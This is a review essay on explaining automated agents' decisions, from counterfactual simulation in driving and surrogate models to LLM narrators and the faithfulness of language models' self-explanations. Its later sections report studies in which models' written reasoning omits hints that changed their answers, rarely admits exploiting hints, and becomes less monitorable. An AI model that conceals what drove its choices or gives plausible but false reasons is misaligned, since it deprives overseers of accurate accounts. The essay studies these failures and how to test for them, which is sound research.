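Lewis Johnson's Debrief program tested a simulated pilot's reasons by replaying a decision with some details changed. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea to explain an automated car's decisions in traffic. Its system, CEMA, needs a way to simulate what the car and the vehicles around it might do, but it doesn't need a causal graph.

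In CEMA's main example, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, so the car changes lanes, and a passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds the simulation to a moment before the lane change and runs it forward 100 times. The other vehicles' destinations and routes vary between runs according to the car's predictions of what they might do. The car changes lanes in some runs and stays in its lane in others.

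To find a purpose, CEMA compares the average results of the two sets of runs:

effect of the lane change = average with the lane change − average without it

The method compares what happens when the car takes an action with what happens when it doesn't, for each part of the car's reward, such as journey time, acceleration and collisions. If the car took 12 seconds to reach its destination when it changed lanes and 15 when it didn't, the effect on journey time would be −3 seconds, and the answer would be that changing lanes will decrease the time to the goal.

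To find a cause, CEMA describes each run by a list of true-or-false features, such as "vehicle 1 is slower than us" and "vehicle 1 is turning right". It then fits a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each feature by how well it predicts the lane change. The features with the largest weights become the reasons. For this question, CEMA starts the runs further back, at the beginning of the car's previous action, so that they also differ in what led up to the decision. It calculates separate weights for the periods before and after the lane change began, because the same feature can make an action more likely at one time and less likely at another.

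The passenger can ask follow-up questions. CEMA explains that changing lanes is faster because vehicle 1 will be slower, and that vehicle 1 will be slower because it will decelerate and turn right. In another scenario, the car merges onto a main road without giving way. When asked what it would have done if vehicle 3 had gone straight instead of stopping, it answers it would have slowed down and given way. For these tests, the researchers translated each question into a structured query by hand.

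Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four driving scenarios, with 100 simulated runs for each question. Its reasons agreed with experts' explanations in all four. After they added irrelevant traffic, CEMA still identified the same main causes in the lane-change scenario with 20 vehicles and 180 features. It also found them with far fewer runs. The researchers tried sample sizes from 5 to 100, drawing 50 samples of each size, and smaller samples mainly made the weights less certain. Replacing the car's predictions about other vehicles with increasingly random ones changed the weights little.

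In a first survey, 54 people wrote their own explanations of the car's behaviour. In a second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw 10 explanations chosen at random from five by CEMA and the 25 human ones with the highest quality ratings. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones averaged 0.16 lower. This difference was not significant, but it was slightly larger and significant when the researchers did not highlight which explanations came from CEMA. Trust in the car rose by 0.11 points after people saw the explanations, from a low base of 1.53.

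These results are only indirect evidence about learned controllers, because the car ran on IGP2, a planning program that searches through possible futures and has an explicit goal and reward. CEMA could in principle explain a neural network that someone can run in a simulator, but these tests did not include one. The experts' explanations came from the paper that introduced IGP2, and Stefano Albrecht worked on both that paper and CEMA. A planner's designers are well placed to explain its actions, but comparing CEMA's explanations with theirs is not the same as checking the planner itself.

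The ranking of causes also doesn't show how they combine. The drone's low battery and the strong wind would both get large weights, whether either one alone was enough to make it turn back or both were needed.

### Borrowing an expert's reasons

An explanation can also come from a person who has watched the machine long enough to know how it behaves. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) used this approach for underwater vehicles. Operators cannot see these vehicles and often have only a limited, unreliable connection to them. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this account into a decision tree, with a behaviour such as "spiralling up" at the top and the possible reasons below it.

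When an operator asks in a chat window why the vehicle is spiralling up, the program checks the tree against the mission's status and history. In one example, it first gives two reasons with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing to get its position from GPS, or it may be moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, the program has more data and gives only the GPS reason, with high confidence. High means above 80%, medium means 40% to 80%, and low means below 40%. *Explainable Autonomy* (2018), a longer paper, reports that the expert helped to choose these levels.

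The tree can also show why something isn't happening. For example, if an operator notices that the vehicle hasn't checked its position for some time, the tree can show that the vehicle isn't allowed to do so on the way to its next destination.

The objection to this method is that it gives the expert's reasons for the vehicle's behaviour, and nothing connects them to the software that produced it. If a fault sent the vehicle to the surface just when a GPS check was due, the program could give the GPS check as the reason, with high confidence. The confidence level measures how well the mission data fit a branch of the expert's tree, not whether the tree matches the software. Sado and colleagues likewise note that after-the-fact explanations in general need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

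Chiyah Garcia and colleagues argue that the method works with any kind of control software, from hand-written rules to deep neural networks. They add that it describes missions in broad terms, without the low-level design of the vehicle, and can give provisional answers while data are still missing. Because the expert belongs to the same group as the operators, the researchers also expect the explanations to fit how operators already think about the vehicle and to help train new operators. They acknowledge that this would not hold for a household robot, whose users understand it very differently from the people who built it.

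The argument about shared understanding gives more reason to think the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful, because an expert who thinks like the operators may also share their mistakes. The tree should work best for routine behaviour, which experts have seen many times, and worst for a rare fault, when the operator most needs to know the true cause.

### A good description can name the wrong cause

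The expert's tree is an informal example of a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to a controller's behaviour and used to explain it. Madumal and colleagues' equations and the descriptions that Hayes and Shah's program builds from predicates play a similar role. A surrogate can match everything the controller has done and still give an incorrect explanation of it.

Suppose the learned drone always started training flights with a full battery, and the charge always dropped below 30% after 25 minutes. The drone learned to turn back after 25 minutes and to ignore the battery reading. A surrogate that uses the rule "turn back when the battery is low" would match every recorded flight. That rule also sounds more sensible than the true one, so the operator has no reason to doubt it. If the operator then launches the drone with a half-full battery, expecting it to return when the charge reaches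 30%, it will keep flying until the battery is empty.

To reveal the error, someone has to change the battery level without changing the flight time and see what the controller does. More flights of the same kind would not reveal it, however many actions the surrogate predicted correctly. A simulator makes the test safe, but it has to run the real controller, because running the surrogate again would only confirm the surrogate's own rule.

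CEMA has an advantage here because its simulations include the car's decision-making program. Gyevnar and colleagues say they avoid a surrogate model, but their logistic regression is a small one, since it predicts the car's action from a list of features. If two features always change together in the simulated runs, the regression cannot show which one the car responds to. In the lane-change example, the vehicle in front slows down because it is turning right, so slowing down and turning right will often occur together.

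In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations* (2024), Gyevnar argues for explanations tied to the particular system, and doubts that after-the-fact methods designed to work with any model can establish trust. An after-the-fact check of the drone with two conditions takes only four runs, pairing a low or full battery with strong or light wind. If the drone turns back in every run except the one with a full battery and light wind, then either a low battery or strong wind is enough to turn it back. If it turns back only when the battery is low and the wind is strong, both are needed. Each further condition doubles the number of runs, and a neural network may behave strangely in an artificial state unlike any in its training.

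### Asking a learned policy questions

Several projects from 2025 use large language models to answer questions about learned policies, and they differ in how much they do to check the cause. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) describes how to train a language model to explain a decision from the states, actions and rewards that preceded it. The model doesn't see the decision itself, so it can't just restate the decision as the explanation, but it can still give the wrong cause. In the drone's records, battery level and flight time predict the return equally well, so hiding the return from the model doesn't help it tell which one was the cause.

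*TalkToAgent* (2025) presents a system in which language models match the user's question to an existing explanation tool and put the result into words. In tests on a controller for four connected tanks, the system could show what would happen under a different action, behaviour or policy. Such comparisons can expose a false cause, but users have to specify the alternative themselves, so an operator who doesn't suspect the flight time wouldn't ask about it.

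*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a newer system from the CEMA group in which the language model chooses the alternatives. The model receives a description of what happened and sends instructions to a simulator. These instructions can remove or add a vehicle, make one act differently from a certain moment, or request information about what one was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text. The model then drafts an explanation and either tries another change or stops. Once it stops or reaches a fixed number of rounds, it writes its final answer.

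Removing a vehicle tests its influence more directly than looking for features that tend to occur together. If the car stays in its lane once vehicle 1 is gone, vehicle 1 made a difference. The tests ran AXIS with five language models on 10 driving scenarios containing up to five vehicles. Compared with baseline methods, AXIS improved the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% for every model. For four of the five, it also improved a reader's accuracy in predicting a vehicle's goal by 23%. Another language model acted as both reader and judge, so these figures do not measure how often AXIS found the true cause.

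A model that selects its own tests may also run too few of them. Removing one vehicle at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If either of two slow vehicles ahead would have made the car change lanes, removing only one would not change the car's decision, so the explanation could wrongly omit both.

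## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can put into words a reason that another program has found, or it can read the trace and choose the reason itself. For the survey drone, the first job means turning "battery 25%, limit 30%; wind 15 m/s, limit 12; either enough" into a sentence. The second means reading the whole flight log and working out why the drone turned back. The operator sees a fluent answer in both cases, but the model has many more chances to make a mistake in the second.

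### What a language model adds to templates

*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, by Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, describes a system for robotic survey boats that doesn't use a language model. A surrogate model predicts which of six behaviours a boat is carrying out, another program estimates how much each variable contributed to the prediction, and a rule-based generator writes the sentence. The system answers three types of question: why the boat did something, why it had to replan, and what it would do if its state were different. Somebody has to write new rules for any other type. The rules can also produce false explanations, as they did in one scenario because a progress variable was misleading after the boat had started its survey.

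With a language model, the operator can phrase the question freely and ask follow-ups. In *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, Kunze, Gunes and colleagues imagine an investigator questioning a factory robot whose arm has injured someone. The investigator asks what the robot did between 10 and 11 last Monday, then whether it worked alone, then whether it saw anyone. The later questions don't mention a time, so the system has to carry the time over from the first. In their design, one program retrieves facts from the robot's data recorder and a language model turns them into an answer. They acknowledge that guaranteeing the model reasons properly from those facts is difficult.

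People also seem to like the wording. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants compared explanations of simulated rescue robots' behaviour. They preferred a language model's explanations to templates filled in from the same information, and did not prefer a human's explanations to the model's. The templates often mentioned unhelpful facts, such as that the robot was not in a certain room, while the model emphasised much the same features as the human. A model used only for wording may therefore still influence which facts an explanation emphasises.

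### Reasons with nothing behind them

An operator may not notice when the model's explanation contains invented facts. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) reports a related study in which participants showed no significant preference between explanations with invented facts and those without.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, show where such inventions can come from. They used two versions of the rescue robots, one that clears rubble and treats victims as soon as it finds them and one that explores every room first. In some positions both versions make the same move, so the right explanation depends on which version is running. GPT-4 explained such moves from three kinds of input, and an expert checked whether 20 explanations from each kind of input identified the robot's strategy.

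| What GPT-4 received | Rescues first | Explores first |
|---|---|---|
| No record of the robot's behaviour | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A sequence of states and actions | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The relevant rules from a surrogate decision tree | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

GPT-4 apparently assumed that a rescue robot was trying to rescue people, which was a good guess for one version of the robot but always wrong for the other. The decision tree corrected this assumption where a raw record of behaviour did not, because the tree had already isolated the conditions that seemed to matter, such as whether a room was unexplored. Even then, GPT-4 identified the exploring robot's specific goal in only 7 of the 20 cases. The tree also only approximates how the robot makes decisions, so if it has learned the wrong rule, the language model will give a fluent but incorrect explanation.

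Giving a model more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) tests a simulated social robot that plays a memory game with a user. The robot runs on a behaviour tree, a branching program common in robotics. The experiment changes one trait of the simulated user, such as attention, and collects explanations of why the robot then behaved differently. A correct set of explanations includes the trait that changed.

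A program that searched a causal model of the game found the trait in all 196 runs where behaviour changed. Two language models received the same causal information, a description of the tree and the full log. The smaller, phi4, found the trait in 6% of runs when asked for one reason and 20% when asked for several. The larger, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, found it in 45% and 53%. When asked for one reason, phi4 also cited nonexistent variables in 188 of its 190 usable answers. Some resembled real variables, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", but "SequenceEffectiveness" corresponded to nothing in the robot.

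The comparison somewhat favors the search, because it returned almost 10 explanations per run on average, and up to 37, which gave it more chances to include the right one than a model restricted to a single reason. Both language models were also small enough to run on one computer, and much stronger ones now exist. But an operator with an unreliable connection may have to use a small model. Whatever the model's size, the search also has the advantage that it changes a variable and calculates whether the robot would have acted differently.

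### Robots that answer from their records

The simplest design leaves the whole explanation to the language model. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes a farm robot whose operator can ask, "What is your next action and why?" The system sends GPT-4o the question, the policy from the robot's planner and the files that define the planning problem, then passes its reply to the operator. Those files contain the reasons for the robot's actions, but the system does not check the reply against them.

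A robot that works for months produces a record too long to fit in one prompt. *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (2024) organises the record as a tree, which a language model searches for events relevant to a question. *Learning to Forget* (2026) builds on this design and also uses pretrained models to create the tree. An answer can then match the tree and still be wrong, because the tree consists partly of another model's descriptions of what happened, which may contain errors.

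*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a narrower role. The robot inspects computer drive cases with a human partner and stores the cost, duration and number of tasks of each run. A program finds the shortest range that contains a chosen share of the past values, and logical rules use it to compare the runs and classify each as typical or atypical. If most runs take 50 to 60 seconds, for example, a run of 90 seconds has an atypical duration, which makes the whole run atypical.

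The rules produce an accurate but long-winded comparison of two runs, and the language model rewrites it. The operator can then ask for a shorter or clearer version. The rewritten explanations were shorter and easier to read, and a similarity score indicated that they kept the meaning. But that score can easily miss a small but important mistake, such as "cheaper" in place of "more expensive", because so little of the text changes.

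The model's input also limits which reasons it can truthfully give. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compares three inputs for a robotic guide dog that uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain its movements. One input contains only obstacle information, while the other two add the route. Without the route, the model has no basis for saying that the robot turned to follow it.

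### Checking each claim against the trace

Software agents built on language models leave a different kind of trace, which mixes tool calls, results, error messages and the agent's own notes. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) use a language model to explain such agents and ordinary code to reject unsupported claims.

Suppose the drone's operator asks a software agent to find a day next week when the wind will stay below 12 m/s and nobody has booked the field. The agent looks up the forecast, which gives 8 m/s for Tuesday. It then tries to open the booking calendar, gets an error, and recommends Tuesday.

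The explaining program first converts the log, whatever its format, into a standard sequence of steps and labels each item as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. The labels keep what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.

Next, a language model splits the goal into requirements that can be checked independently. Here, the requirements are that the wind is low enough on Tuesday and that the field is free that day.

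The model then goes through the steps and records, for each requirement, whether the agent treated it as settled and what evidence the agent had. The model infers the first from the agent's next action. The agent treated both requirements as settled when it recommended Tuesday. The evidence can be internal (the agent's own notes and tool inputs) or external (the results from its tools).

Every positive entry must point to an item in the trace. If the model claims that the agent had external evidence for a free field, it must cite a tool result. Code discards the claim if the cited item doesn't exist or has the wrong type. An optional check tests whether the item's content supports the requirement, which the calendar's error message does not.

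Code then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence and assigns one of eight labels:

| Did the agent treat it as settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
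| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The wind requirement is "externally grounded" by the forecast, and the requirement for a free field is "ungrounded". If the agent had looked for another calendar after the error, the field requirement would have been a "genuine gap", because the agent would have been acting as if it still had to find out whether the field was free. If the calendar had shown that the field was free and the agent had kept looking, the label would have been "missed external evidence".

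Finally, a language model writes the narrative from this report, with instructions to add nothing. The operator might read, "The agent chose Tuesday because the forecast was 8 m/s. It could not open the booking calendar and had no evidence that the field was free." A model summarising the raw trace could easily have written that the agent chose Tuesday because the wind was low and the field was free.

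The label "self-grounded" counts as a match between behaviour and evidence, but the evidence may be only the agent's own note that the field was free. "Missed external evidence" counts as a mismatch, although an agent that checks a calendar twice may just be careful.

### How well the checks worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. Three agents each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. The first agent alternated between reasoning and using tools. The second planned, acted and reflected in a loop. The third agent's traces came from TRAIL, a public collection. The first two agents also each answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts.

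The full method was compared with two simpler ones that used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In one, the model filled in the whole report in a single attempt, and the usual narrator turned it into text. In the other, the model explained the raw trace directly. This direct method failed to produce an explanation for 99 traces, even with 20 attempts each, while the full method always produced one. The free Gemini plan's limit on prompt length caused some of these failures.

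Human annotators wrote their own reports for 32 traces. The full method's reports matched 82% of the requirements in the human reports, counted step by step, while the single-attempt reports matched 6%. An entry with any wrong status or pointer counted as an error. The full method did worst on the TRAIL traces, at 64%, which contain mainly the agent's reasoning and no explicit calls to external tools.

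People and a second language model (the judge) then rated the explanations. For the explanations that both rated, the table gives the share of positive ratings from people, then the share from the judge.

| | Full method (32) | Single-attempt report (31) | Direct explanation (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 100% / 97% | 87% / 48% | 48% / 26% |
| Complete | 94% / 94% | 48% / 71% | 70% / 100% |
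| Well written | 94% / 100% | 87% / 100% | 57% / 48% |
| Good overall | 97% / 91% | 55% / 68% | 22% / 83% |

People found most of the direct explanations complete but fewer than half of them faithful. The judge rated 23 of the explanations and found all 23 complete and 83% good overall. People rated 22% of those 23 good overall, and 31% of all 26 that they assessed. An organisation that relied on the judge's overall score would have thought the direct method nearly as good as the full one.

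Agreement between the judge and people, measured by weighted kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.63 for faithfulness, 0.52 for writing, 0.41 for overall quality and 0.28 for completeness. The judge was most useful for faithfulness, where it rejected 14 of the 16 explanations that people had rejected, but also about 20 that people had accepted. To rate faithfulness, people compared each explanation with the original trace, while the judge used the full method's report. This difference favored explanations written from that report.

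On the larger set of traces, the judge rated the full method 0.62 points higher than the direct one overall on a four-point scale, but only 0.07 points higher for completeness. On the smaller set, people's completeness ratings for the two methods differed by 0.85 points. The human results are more convincing but cover only 12 questions.

Even a perfect score wouldn't establish what caused the recommendation. The trace shows that the agent had a forecast of 8 m/s and then recommended Tuesday, but not that the forecast led to the recommendation. The agent might have recommended the first day on any list it saw, and the wind requirement would still be externally grounded. Vineis and colleagues accept that their method can explain only what the trace records, and it doesn't rerun the agent. To find out whether the forecast mattered, someone would have to change it to 20 m/s and see whether the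 agent still recommended Tuesday.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Researchers have run tests of this kind on vision-language-action models that drive cars. Such a model is a neural network that takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path for the vehicle. It might write "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then output a path along which the car slows down. Unlike a narrator working from a log, the model writes its reason first, so the reason could affect the path.

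A language model's training data don't guarantee that its explanation will give the real reason for an action. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes one way to produce example reasons. A program measures what a car did in a recorded drive, such as slowing or moving left. Several vision-language models then propose reasons based on the scene and the measured action, and the system keeps the one they agree on most. A model trained on these examples learns the reasons an onlooker would give, which may not be the driver's.

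*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models understand what matters in a scene. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian waiting at the crosswalk and a parked vehicle. The car can proceed because the light is green, the pedestrian would matter only if they stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, and four scored below chance. A model's score did not predict the accuracy of its paths, although with so few models only a strong relationship would have shown up.

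The most direct evidence comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the images the same, edited the model's stated reason and measured how far the path moved. They either deleted the reason or rewrote it to call for a different manoeuvre, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left". Rewording can shift the path even when the meaning stays the same, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows the effects of deleting and rewriting the reason as percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.

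| Model | Reason deleted | Reason changed to a different manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% |
| ORION | 7% | −1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to whether there was any text than to the manoeuvre it described. ORION drove much the same path when the text specified a different manoeuvre. The two Alpamayo models responded more to the content, but even for them its effect was at most a fifth that of losing the cameras.

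If the text wrongly describes the road as clear, the car should ignore it and stop for the pedestrian its cameras show. The stated reason could also be correct without affecting the path, if the pedestrian caused both the text and the braking. Manalu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on three of the models, in which they erased the object named in the reason from the images and ran the models again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text does depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new reason.

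They also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths that followed. When AutoVLA's reason called for a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. The path matched the reason in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance. This test may be too strict for small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges right in a lane that bends left can still end up further left.

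AutoVLA's reasons described its direction well, even though changing their content barely affected the car's path. Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to changes in its text, but its driving was among the worst at matching that text. Checking that a car does what it announces is useful to an operator, but it doesn't show why the car did it.

Developers can train a model to connect the two more closely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward for this:

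reward = tanh(α × [log P(path, given images and reason) − log P(path, given images only)])

P is the probability that the model assigns to its own path, α is a scaling factor, and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. If the reason doubles the probability of the path and α is 1, the reward is 0.6. If the reason makes no difference, the reward is 0. This encourages reasons that fit the path. But "I am moving left to avoid the cyclist" could get the full reward just for "I am moving left", whether or not the car had responded to a cyclist.

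## Can a language-model agent report its own reasons?

A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it produced an output or took an action. The software agent that recommended Tuesday for the drone's next flight could give one before acting by writing out its reasoning, as in "Thursday looks windy and Tuesday looks calm, so I will suggest Tuesday." It could also give one afterwards, answering the operator's question "Why Tuesday?" by saying that Tuesday had the lightest wind.

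The model generates its actions and its explanations of them in the same way as any other text. It converts the words so far into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through many layers of calculation. The last layer scores every possible next word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This process does not force the words to describe the calculation that produced them.

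As with the driving models, reasoning written beforehand may have little effect on the action, even though the model reads it back before choosing. The model may already be likely to choose Tuesday for another reason, such as a remark by the operator about being free that day. An answer written afterwards cannot affect the action. The model can write it from the conversation alone, and a stranger who read the same forecast and recommendation would probably give the same reason.

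*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents store their written reasoning in memory and reuse it, so one unsupported step can influence many later actions. The paper calls reasoning faithful if the evidence available to the agent supports it. Such support doesn't show what produced the action, and neither do the labels that Vineis and colleagues use.

### Planting a cue

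Researchers can test a self-explanation by adding a possible influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Suppose the operator's request includes "I'm hoping for Tuesday", and the agent recommends Tuesday, giving the wind as its reason. If it recommends Thursday when the operator leaves out the remark, the remark changed the recommendation, and the explanation was unfaithful because it omitted this.

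Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. It added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and a leaked answer key. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. A companion paper by Young, however, describes 25% as a low for some types of hint, not as an overall rate. Reasoning that left out the hint also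 tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an account is faithful. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the figures depend partly on the classification method.

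An operator may see only a model's final answer, not the reasoning before it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the reasoning and the final answer for keywords related to the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
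| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of the cases, the answer did not mention the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate in the other study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of its cases.

Keyword counts are a rough measure, though. The keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily turn up by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. A model might also mention the professor only to dismiss the professor's opinion. And some of the wrong answers may have matched the hint by coincidence.

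*Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that the model's written reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning a reader can tell less from it about what the model is doing.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Cue experiments can reveal that an explanation leaves something out, but they don't measure how much of it is accurate. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less informative as models improve, because stronger models are less easily swayed by cues. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

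In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in one or two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second language model, the predictor, guesses what the first will answer for the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is:

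gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The explanations removed 30% of its errors. A gain of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains ranging from 11% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 extra correct predictions per hundred. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

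Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue straight again.

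A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it is only a good guess. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
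| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that each family's own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and take this as evidence of self-knowledge. But the table can also be read as showing that most of the benefit doesn't depend on the model knowing anything special about itself, because an outsider who saw only the question and the answer could supply about nine-tenths of it.

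Even the remaining tenth may not come from any record of the decision. A model that generally treats age as important in heart disease will tend to use age in its diagnosis and mention it in its explanation, because the same weights produce both. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the risk that such a hidden factor shapes an explanation directly, and proposes training on small edits to the prompt to address it. For example, a model might judge someone generous for staying late to finish a colleague's report, and the edit adds that the person did so "secretly". If the judgment changes, the new explanation should mention the secrecy.

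### Objections to self-explanations and to their tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Theirs is an opinion paper with no experiments of its own, and it gives three reasons for doubt:

- The model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to the process that produced the answer.
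- Asking for an explanation can change the decision, so the two are not separate.
- Models tend to agree with users and to invent facts, and can therefore give coherent but misleading reasons.

The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations is some evidence against a complete lack of access, although shared opinions could also account for it. They varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, but the model had to explain itself either way, so the experiment does not settle whether asking for an explanation changes the decision. The misleading explanations they found, such as the one about the swerving car, support the third objection.

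Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that most existing tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. These tests typically remove or alter part of the input and check whether the output changes. They depend on three assumptions, which apply to the prediction test to different degrees.

| Assumption | Objection | How far it affects the prediction test |
|---|---|---|
| Models give the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | The same model can give different answers and explanations each time it runs | Some effect. With perfect knowledge of each model's usual answers, the gain would have been 77.8% for one model and 91% for another, but both scored about 35% |
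| A model decides similar cases alike only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change the answer | Probably little, because the researchers compared predictions for the same cases with and without explanations, and rewording the prompts did not change the conclusion |
| Each part of the input contributes separately | A model may answer from general knowledge after someone deletes the relevant words, or react to the strangeness of the edited text | Little, because the cases are real records and can differ in two features at once |

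These objections therefore weaken tests that delete words more than they weaken the positive result. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention the study by Mayne and colleagues but exclude prediction tests from their discussion because, they say, such tests are rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

The low acknowledgment rates and the positive gains can both be accurate, because an explanation can leave out the professor's hint and still contain useful information about how the model diagnoses heart disease. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures that may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

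The positive result is most relevant when an operator asks what an agent will probably do in similar circumstances. It is much weaker support for believing the reason an agent gives for a particular action. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety is critical. Their tasks were also yes-or-no judgments about short descriptions, while an agent may take dozens of steps with several tools.

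Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer people to evaluate self-explanations as arguments, partly by whether they lead to better decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so people still need to check that explanations are faithful.

### Do models have access to their own states?

People know they are hungry without watching themselves eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to introduce privileged access, a way of knowing one's own state that no one else has. A model would have privileged access if its reports depended on its activations and not only on text that anyone could read.

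Apparent examples of self-report can be misleading. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work found that the model had relied on features of the sentence that any reader could have used.

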